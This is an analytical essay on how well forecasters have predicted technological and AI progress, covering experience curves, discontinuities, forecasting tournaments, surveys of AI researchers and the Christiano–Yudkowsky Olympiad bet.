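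In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested whether knowing why costs fall improves forecasts. They used Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles (about 23% for solar modules, on their estimate). Across 51 technologies, Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than extending the cost trend over time, even though they gave it the true future production figures. Production usually grows at a steady rate, so the two methods make nearly the same forecast.

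But a trend in total cost can hide parts that change at different rates. In *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026), the cost of solar modules and the other costs of building a solar plant both fall by about 12% a year. Wind turbines get about 4% cheaper a year, but the other costs of a wind farm have not fallen. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar falls to about $8 by 2050. A forecast that only extended the past trend in total wind costs would not predict that floor.

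### When the forecasters all err on one side

Baumgärtner and Farmer also write that people could have predicted the fall in renewable costs much earlier by extending past trends. A few did, but they got little attention. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most models of the energy economy overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast people would install them. Cheap solar power surprised most of the experts, even though it was foreseeable.

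Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts with trend models. They checked forecasts from various past years against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models came closer than the experts, but every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was probably because government policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector.

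Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) report in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past forecasts often find experts seriously overconfident, with outcomes falling outside their stated ranges too often. So when a result lands outside an expert's range, the range may simply have been too narrow.

### Forecasts of particular inventions

Costs are the easy case because forecasters can extend past figures. Forecasts that some new device will exist are closer to what Popper had in mind. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) covers 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from a novel. Army scientists scored each forecast from 0 to 1 by the extent to which the technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a fully tested system. The average score was 0.76.

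Other studies give very different figures. Kott and Perconti cite a review by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14% of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 38–39% of shorter-term ones. Much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if the event came within 30% of the predicted interval, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2020 had to come true between 2014 and 2026. Kott and Perconti gave full credit for anything that existed by 2020, however early it came, and it is much easier to predict that something will exist by a distant date than when it will arrive.

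Accuracy also varied by field. In Kott and Perconti's set, forecasts about sensing, computing and communication averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Richard Albright had found a similar split in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80% were right in computing and communication, and less than half in other fields. Albright attributed this to the steady trends in capability and cost that computing already had by 1967. If he is right, even forecasts of particular devices did well mainly where there was a steady trend to extrapolate.

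None of these scores measures how much new technology arrives without a forecast, which is the figure needed to judge claims that "nobody predicted this". The researchers began with forecasts and checked whether they came true, so an invention that nobody mentioned could not lower the score. Kott and Perconti call this a far more profound limitation than the others they list.

### Sudden jumps

A partial substitute is to count how often technologies have jumped ahead of their own trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts and last substantially updated in 2020, measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the jump is 95 years. AI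 Impacts counts jumps of at least 10 years, calls those of at least 100 years large, and calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to make the break unmistakable.

The group examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least 10 years' progress, in 20 of the trends. Of the 88 jumps, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust, and these came from ten events. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which put the speed of messages across the ocean about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Grace (2020), who led the work, lists five other events that caused smaller robust jumps.

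These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this by examining 50 technologies that he hadn't chosen for their jumps. He judged that 12 had probably had a big jump, and guessed that about 4 of those jumps would prove large and robust on closer study. On that rough estimate, about one technology in twelve has had a jump that extending its earlier trend would not have predicted.

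How often jumps appear also depends on what people measure. They appeared in 13 of 16 trends for single features of a product, such as ship size or building height, but in only 2 of 6 trends for measures closer to a product's purpose, and none of those jumps was large. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy per kilogram of explosive, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar.

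AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten years of progress at the previous rate in the ratings of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It also found none in image recognition in 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest by a wide margin and helped start the current AI boom, though the earlier trend covered only two years. But measuring jumps in years makes them harder to achieve in fields that already move fast. At Farmer and Lafond's rates, a ten-year jump would require solar modules to become 63% cheaper overnight, and transistors nearly 150 times cheaper. An AI result could therefore surprise everyone in the field and still fall well short of a ten-year jump.

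### Early forecasts of AI

AI has a long record of forecasts that were too optimistic. Muehlhauser (2016), writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, traced many of them to their original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match forty years after his prediction. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion in science by about 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

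Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but finds that people often exaggerate it. They quote Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and leave out his long list of jobs in which humans would keep an advantage. They also quote a 1970 article in *Life* magazine in which Marvin Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

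A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a fairer picture of opinion at the time. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. The boldest forecasts came from a minority, and people remember them because they failed so badly. This is the same selection problem as before, but here it favours the sceptics.

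Muehlhauser found that after about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because the early failures had embarrassed researchers. Forecasts since 2022 have more often been too cautious, and discounting optimistic AI forecasts because of the 1960s would have made that error worse.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, do not try to say when it will arrive. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that it can be easy to predict that a technology is coming but hard to predict when. The physicist Leo Szilard foresaw nuclear chain reactions and in 1939 wrote a letter warning the United States about atomic weapons, but he could not have added that the first bomb would be ready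 for testing in six years.

Extending a cost curve, as Farmer and Lafond do, predicts roughly how fast a technology will improve but not what anyone will discover. Szilard foresaw the discovery itself without knowing when it would arrive. The trend in explosives would not have helped him, because at their earlier rate of improvement they would have taken thousands of years to match the bomb. Popper's argument applies less to Szilard than it seems to, because the central idea was already known in 1939 and most of what remained was to make it work.

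The distinction is reasonable, and Yudkowsky and Soares are right that not knowing when AI will arrive is different from knowing that it is far off. But it can make forecasts too hard to test, because a prediction with no date can't be proved wrong by any particular date, and its author can call every awkward question about the next few years a hard call. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere complains that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. He adds that long debates there in 2021 about how AI would develop did not lead to a string of large bets.

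Szilard's claim could be tested without a date. A chain reaction requires each splitting uranium atom to release enough neutrons to split others, and physicists measured those neutrons in 1939. If there had been too few, Szilard would have been wrong. An easy call about AI deserves the same trust if its author can name a comparable result that would count against it well before the predicted outcome.

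The distinction also weakens an argument that Yudkowsky and Soares make on the same page, where they list cases in which AI progress surprised forecasters. If dates are hard calls, forecasters should often get them wrong, so these errors are weak evidence that AI progress is unusually fast unless they are larger or more one-sided than errors about other technologies.

### How much surprise is normal

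Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a rough standard for this. The table uses their estimates for three technologies, including the allowance for runs of good and bad years, and gives the typical forecast error in years of progress. An error of 2 means the cost ends up where the trend would have put it two years earlier or later. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than the figure shown.

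| Technology | 2 years ahead, from 33 yearly changes | 2 years ahead, from 5 | 10 years ahead, from 33 | 10 years ahead, from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.8 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| DNA sequencing | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 7.0 |
| Solar modules | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10.7 |

These errors assume a forecaster who extends the trend sensibly, and they cover only technologies that did keep improving. The columns for five yearly changes match AI benchmarks more closely, because few benchmarks have longer records. On those figures, a two-year forecast should be at least a year too cautious about one time in seven for transistors and more than one time in three for solar modules. The chance that the technology is three years ahead of the forecast is one in six for solar modules but less than one in a thousand for transistors. Whether a surprise is extraordinary therefore depends on how erratic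 progress usually is. People who call an AI result unprecedented seldom say which of these technologies they are comparing it with.

The number of people who missed a result matters less than it seems. In this model, everyone who makes a forecast in the same month faces the same later shocks, so a hundred forecasters who were all too cautious count as one surprise. Repeated errors in the same direction over several separate periods are harder to explain by chance. They may mean that progress has sped up, or that forecasters keep expecting less progress than the trend implies. Energy modellers, for example, repeatedly overestimated the cost of solar power while it kept falling at about 12% a year.

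## What surveys and forecasting tournaments predicted, and what happened

Since 2022 several organisations have collected dated, checkable forecasts about AI from large groups of people, and many of the dates have now passed. When the forecasters were wrong, they usually underestimated AI progress. That pattern is partly due to the pace of AI progress and partly to how people chose and scored the forecasts.

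### Scoring a probability

The accuracy of a probability forecast is usually measured by its Brier score, since a forecast of 30% isn't simply right or wrong when the event happens. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happens, and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and saying 50% always scores 0.25.

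Squaring the difference gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If an event has a true probability *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the average score is

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The *q*(1 − *q*) term is due to chance, and the rest is zero when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes there is a 30% chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying 30%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by rounding down to zero.

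A single score means little, though. In 2022 a group of superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions) gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. The forecast scores 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. But even a perfect judge of probabilities would score that badly on about one in 43 events they gave a 2.3% chance.

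Experts in the same study gave a probability of 8.6%, which scores 0.84. The two scores are close, although the experts thought gold was nearly four times as likely. Some analysts prefer a score that uses the logarithm of the probability, because it separates small probabilities more sharply.

Superforecasters generally predict events better than ordinary forecasters. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. So when they give a 2.3% chance to something that then happens, it is worth asking whether they were unlucky or had misjudged the subject.

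### Forecasts whose dates have passed

The 2.3% comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments, according to the announcement *Forecasting Research Institute just released a new report*. Of the 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025.

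The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities that participants had given to what AI then achieved:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
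| Its score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters' four misses are probably closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones, because better language models raised AI's results in all four cases. Multiplying the four probabilities together gives about one chance in 32,000, but that calculation assumes the misses were independent. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the tournament closed, and investment in the field grew sharply.

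The 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey, with its nearly exact median forecast for FrontierMath, did much better. Every question in it had a deadline at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
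| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts were nearly exact on two benchmarks, a little too high on one, and too low on two. The 13-point miss on OSWorld is hard to interpret because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025. The 20-point miss on Cybench is easier to interpret. Based on the reasons some respondents gave, Epoch AI's reviewer thinks many respondents didn't extend the existing trend and expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores in hacking.

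Fewer than two in five respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. If they judged their uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges should contain it. Leaving out OSWorld, whose final score Epoch AI later corrected, the share of ranges that contained the result averaged exactly 80% across the benchmarks.

Away from benchmarks the same people did worse. The organisers asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. (OpenAI abolished a fourth rating, for persuasion, so nobody could settle that question.)

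Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half.

The two sets of forecasts with firm deadlines differed in accuracy. The 2022 participants badly underestimated progress over the next three years. The 2025 survey's forecasters, who were looking only one year ahead and already knew about ChatGPT and its successors, predicted benchmark progress about right.

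### Forecasts that results overtook early

Many of the most quoted misses come from forecasts with later deadlines. Since mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly questioned the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined. The panel has over 330 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, it also has 60 superforecasters, who either placed in the top 2% of an earlier American government tournament or are certified by the forecasting company Good Judgment. Members of the public answer too.

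One recent question concerned the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR measures as the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that an AI system completes at a given success rate, here 80%. The best figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was above the public's median forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

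Todd describes a similar result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. Todd forecast a score of 23% for the end of 2026, well above the average forecast in any of the panel's groups, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Forecasts were closer on one LEAP question that reached its deadline. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%.

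The forecast that missed by the most years came from AI researchers. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran its fourth survey of them since 2016. It wrote to 19,874 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and analysed 1,580 replies. The respondents' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

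Researchers may have given 2026 some chance even though their median was 2054. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that respondents to these surveys give three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement. Someone who gave even odds by 2054, and thought the chance was the same every year, would have put about 4% on a solution by September 2026. That is still a bad miss, but it is comparable to the superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold and much less absurd than being 28 years out.

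Other experts had already come to expect it sooner. Murphy and colleagues report that in the first LEAP surveys, in 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. "Substantially help" is an easier standard, so the two figures don't show how far opinion moved in those months. Todd, one of the more bullish panelists, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027.

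### Todd's ranking of the forecasters

In October 2026 Todd compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. By this account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

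Some other evidence supports the first part of this ranking. In the 2022 tournament, the average probability experts gave to AI's achievements was more than twice the superforecasters' average. The public expected less progress than experts did in 71% of LEAP forecasts, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

But the gap between experts and superforecasters may be closing or even reversing. In the spring 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as experts had.

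The verdict on company leaders is less well supported. Experts and superforecasters on the panel gave numerical answers to the same questions on the same dates. Company leaders' views come mostly from interviews and essays, so someone has to decide afterwards which remarks count as forecasts and what they meant. A six-month forecast that takes 18 months is also wrong by a factor of three. If a superforecaster had said 18 months and the result had come in six, it would be natural to call that a serious underestimate of the pace of progress, so "only a little" too optimistic seems generous at that end of the range.

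Todd's comparison is still useful because it includes Todd's own failures and covers several kinds of forecast. But much of it dates from before the forecasts were due.

### Why scoring early makes forecasters look too slow

Forecasts that underestimate progress can be proved wrong sooner than forecasts that overestimate it. If someone predicts that the best score at the end of 2026 will be 32%, a model that scores 33% in March has already proved the forecast too low. A forecast of 97% can't be proved too high until the year is over, even if it is far off.

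If unbiased forecasters predict that 100 milestones will each arrive in four years, half will arrive early and half late. After two years, perhaps 20 have arrived, so all 20 forecasts known to be wrong by then were too slow. Someone reviewing the failed forecasts at that point would conclude that forecasters had consistently underestimated the pace of progress. At the four-year mark, 50 forecasts have proved too slow and 50 too fast.

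When Todd wrote on 24 October 2026, the end-of-year forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons still had two months to run, and the mathematical forecast for 2054 had 28 years. None of them could yet be shown to have predicted faster progress than occurred. The researchers also gave dates for other milestones, and a reader who hears only about the one that AI seems to have reached can't tell how the rest are going.

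The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament may have the same problem to a small degree. Participants forecast the year in which AI would first win gold. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would presumably still be open and would not be among the 38 with known answers. By contrast, participants answered the climate questions with values for 2024, so those forecasts could turn out too high or too low.

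Different deadlines can also distort comparisons between groups. A forecast can be shown to be too fast only after its deadline has passed. That can already have happened to company leaders' predictions about the next six months, but not to a researcher's prediction for 2054 or a panelist's for the end of this year. This alone could explain some of the difference between "too optimistic" leaders and "too slow" experts, though probably not most of it.

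One way to grade a forecast before its final deadline is to measure pace instead of counting failures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario they helped write in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. They compared each measure's actual change with the change predicted in the scenario by that date. They found that progress in 2025 was about 65% of the predicted pace, so changes that took a year in the scenario would take about 18 months. Their preliminary figure with data up to July 2026 was 75%, which still meant the forecast was too fast.

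The same method also gives a fairer account of forecasts of slow progress. LEAP experts expected time horizons to grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in about eight months. Within three weeks, the Mythos result covered almost nine-tenths of that growth in proportional terms. That much growth from a single model is a clear sign that the forecast was too low, but it doesn't show how far too low, because time horizons rise in steps when companies release new models.

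Unbiased forecasters will often see AI reach their year-end figure a month or two early. They should rarely see it score more than double their figure with a whole year left, as Todd did with LiveCodeBench Pro. Scoring forecasts before their deadline therefore explains why nearly all of the misses on such lists are underestimates, but it doesn't explain misses this large.

### Whether the forecasters underrate all technology

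If forecasters underestimate every new technology, their underestimates of AI are weak evidence of how fast it is progressing. The climate questions in the 2022 tournament partly test for this bias, and both superforecasters and experts were too optimistic on two of them. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million.

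The participants were too hopeful about these technologies and too cautious about AI, so a general habit of caution is unlikely to explain the AI results. Two questions about young, subsidy-dependent industries aren't enough to rule it out, and energy modellers underestimated solar power for years. But the AI misses are better evidence of surprising progress than they would be if the participants had underestimated everything.

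These results are weaker evidence that nobody could have done better. Across all 38 questions, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate and may have beaten the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that this was partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

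That caveat matters here because a forecast of no change must have done terribly on MMLU, and a trend line drawn in 2022 would not necessarily have predicted Olympiad gold. Still, the participants' judgement overall added little to a simple trend, so a result they missed was not necessarily unpredictable. The AI Digest respondents who underestimated Cybench also seem to have neglected the trend.

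Researchers have also repeatedly moved their forecasts earlier. AI Impacts asks them when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If a group's estimates already reflect everything it knows, its next revision is equally likely to be a surprise in either direction, and each year without the event should make the date slightly later. Instead, the date became earlier each time, by 12 years between 2022 and 2023. The respondents differ from one survey to the next, but this looks more like a series of surprises at how fast AI is moving than one unlucky guess.

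These results don't show whose forecasts to trust about the more distant future. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of the long-term risks to humanity. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later. Someone can correctly forecast rising scores and still think benchmarks are weak evidence of when machines will do every job. Participants in the 2022 tournament also disagreed about timing, with superforecasters giving a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and experts giving 9%.

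### Who answers

The accuracy of forecasts for 2025 depended on who made them. The AI Digest recruited its respondents mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. Most had some experience in AI but not much, half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. They expected faster progress than nearly everyone else. Their median forecast was about right on benchmarks, which is consistent with most people having been too cautious.

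The AI researchers who said 2054 were more numerous and more senior, but only about one in ten of those invited replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts is also concerned about who was invited. It chose people by their publications, and the leading AI companies now publish less in the places it used, so the sample probably has too few of the researchers closest to the new models. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes how the organisers of the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers tried to measure who was missing, but checks on who replies can't correct for leaving out people who were never invited.

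Researchers answered the survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish their answers until September 2026, the same month as the apparent solution of a Millennium Prize problem. The 2054 figure was a forecast made in advance, but it reflected what researchers thought nearly two years earlier. It would be unfair to them to quote it as what experts believed just before the result.

### Which questions get asked

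The forecasting site Metaculus ran an earlier tournament on AI progress, which Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed the 69 of its 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They had overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers, and perhaps slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies. Prieto found no sign of bias across the questions as a whole.

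Someone could therefore, by choosing the category, use the same tournament to show that forecasts were too slow, too fast, or about right. Prieto reasonably doubts that all the categories deserve equal weight. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. Benchmarks are closer to what people mean by AI progress, but companies work hard to raise their scores on well-known ones. All the AI results that the Forecasting Research Institute singled out from its 2022 tournament were test scores of some kind.

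The wording of a question can matter more than its topic. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2042. When it asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to justify, and AI Impacts can't fully explain it. Researchers also expected machines to outdo people at every task 12 years before solving a famous open problem in mathematics. That isn't quite a contradiction, since people hadn't solved those problems either, but it suggests that respondents didn't check their answers against each other. If the same people can give dates half a century apart for similar events, a miss of a decade or two on one of them may be due to the wording of the question as much as to the pace of AI progress.

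LEAP also had a wording problem. Its organisers asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had most closely followed a rapid-progress scenario. The average expert said 23%, and the institute's report first presented this as the probability of the scenario. But a panelist who is sure that progress will be slower, and expects 23% of colleagues to disagree, would give the same answer. The blogger titotal describes the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later corrected the report.

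Part of the remedy is to select questions automatically. Zhang, Tetlock and their co-authors built ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict world events, from 1,000 questions that a program generates and regularly replaces. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted. A list of questions about AI, chosen by a fixed rule and scored only at the deadline, would include many dull measures that hardly change. It would also show how often AI progress exceeds forecasts on measures that nobody picked for being exciting.

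## Predictions and bets by named people

Surveys and tournaments pool forecasts from many people, most of whom have no detailed theory of AI. People who argue about AI in public usually do have one, and they often claim that events have confirmed it. Dated predictions from two such people could test their theories as well as their judgement. The best-documented attempt at such a test took months of argument and produced one bet.

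### An argument about the past

In 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led alignment work at OpenAI, argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected economic growth to speed up in visible stages, so that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to carry on much as usual until an AI passed some threshold and killed everyone.

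Yudkowsky and Christiano each thought that past AI results favoured his own view. Yudkowsky wrote scornfully of people caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo (a program that beat the best human Go players), GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) and AlphaFold 2 (a program that predicts protein shapes). Christiano replied that GPT-3 was much closer to his own expectations than to Yudkowsky's, and that AlphaGo hadn't surprised him. He asked Yudkowsky to put predictions on record, because he thought that otherwise they would meet again in five years and each say that in hindsight the evidence looked good for his side.

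Yudkowsky answered that it was no use for Christiano to say afterwards that GPT-3 hadn't surprised him. He credited Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, with clearly predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3. He wrote that somebody can always draw a straight line through past results "once they know which graph to draw". He had made a similar point in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript of their conversation that September. He argued there that however suddenly powerful AI arrives, people will be able to find earlier systems that resembled it and conclude that it was not unprecedented.

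A commenter, Matthew Barnett, posted a graph of how well language models predict a standard set of text, which showed GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern Branwen objected that nobody extending that trend in 2018 could have said which abilities would appear at which point on it. Both seem right, because GPT-3's performance on Barnett's measure was fairly predictable, but the abilities that made people care about it were much less so.

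### Why they could hardly find a bet

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything, but Yudkowsky doubted that they could agree on terms. In *Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky*, another transcript from the same debate, Yudkowsky explains that both men thought their theories fitted the present world, so neither had a bold prediction about the next few years. He imagined pointing to a trend, such as AI taking less and less time to go from matching people at a task to far surpassing them. Christiano would bet on the trend continuing, and Yudkowsky would have to protest, "No that is MY trend". Scott Alexander made the same diagnosis in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that both men expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to end with everyone suddenly dying, and the two worlds look alike until then.

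Yudkowsky named some events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. They included ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the end of the world. Christiano didn't expect the programmers' salaries, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after people had overcome the danger of AI pursuing the wrong goals. He was willing to bet on the economy doubling, but on the terms he suggested, Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the end of the world was already close.

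Christiano also complained that he was constantly offering rough numerical guesses, while Yudkowsky would say that he "would not be surprised at all" by a run of shocking headlines about computers proving theorems. Someone who states fifty probabilities will have a few embarrassing ones on record, and will look less wise in retrospect than someone who only lists things that wouldn't surprise them. Christiano thought this was a large part of why people avoid making forecasts.

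The complaint is fair, and the remedy is to compare two people only on questions where both gave a number. Christiano suggested doing this in batches. For example, Yudkowsky might give each of five startling events a 20% chance, and Christiano might give each 5%. If none of them happened, Christiano would earn some credit, with a likelihood ratio of (0.95/0.80)<sup>5</sup>, or about 2.4, in his favour.

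### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found a disagreement about mathematics. Christiano first guessed that AI was significantly more than five years from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When pressed for numbers, he gave 1% for 2024 and then less than 4% by the end of 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus gave about 8% for 2025, and Yudkowsky said his own probability was at least 16%.

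Christiano then went through the problems from ten past Olympiads. He thought four of the exams were probably beyond an impressive theorem-proving program, four were tough but possible, and two were within its reach. Four correct answers out of six are sometimes enough for gold. He wrote that he felt bad about his 4% forecast and raised it to 8%, but he kept 4% for a separate forecast that AI would solve the hardest problem.

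Christiano published the final terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, putting his own probability below 8% and Yudkowsky's above 16%. He later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. They bet no money, only what Christiano called epistemic credit.

Christiano conceded after AI reached gold level in July 2025. Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, two days after OpenAI announced its own. Willison notes that both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth.

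Christiano's forecast about the hardest problem held, partly because of how he had defined "hardest". He had said it would usually be number 6, but would be number 3 in years when number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 was algebra. That was the case in 2024, when a Google DeepMind system solved number 6 but failed number 3. The system also took up to three days on some problems, far longer than the contest allows. Yudkowsky never gave a number for the hardest problem, so this forecast gave Christiano no advantage over him.

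### What the result was worth

Yudkowsky gave the gold medal a probability of 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.92/0.84, or 1.1, in Christiano's favour. Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better forecaster should now put Yudkowsky's chance at 67%. Both did badly in absolute terms, with Brier scores of 0.71 for Yudkowsky and 0.85 for Christiano.

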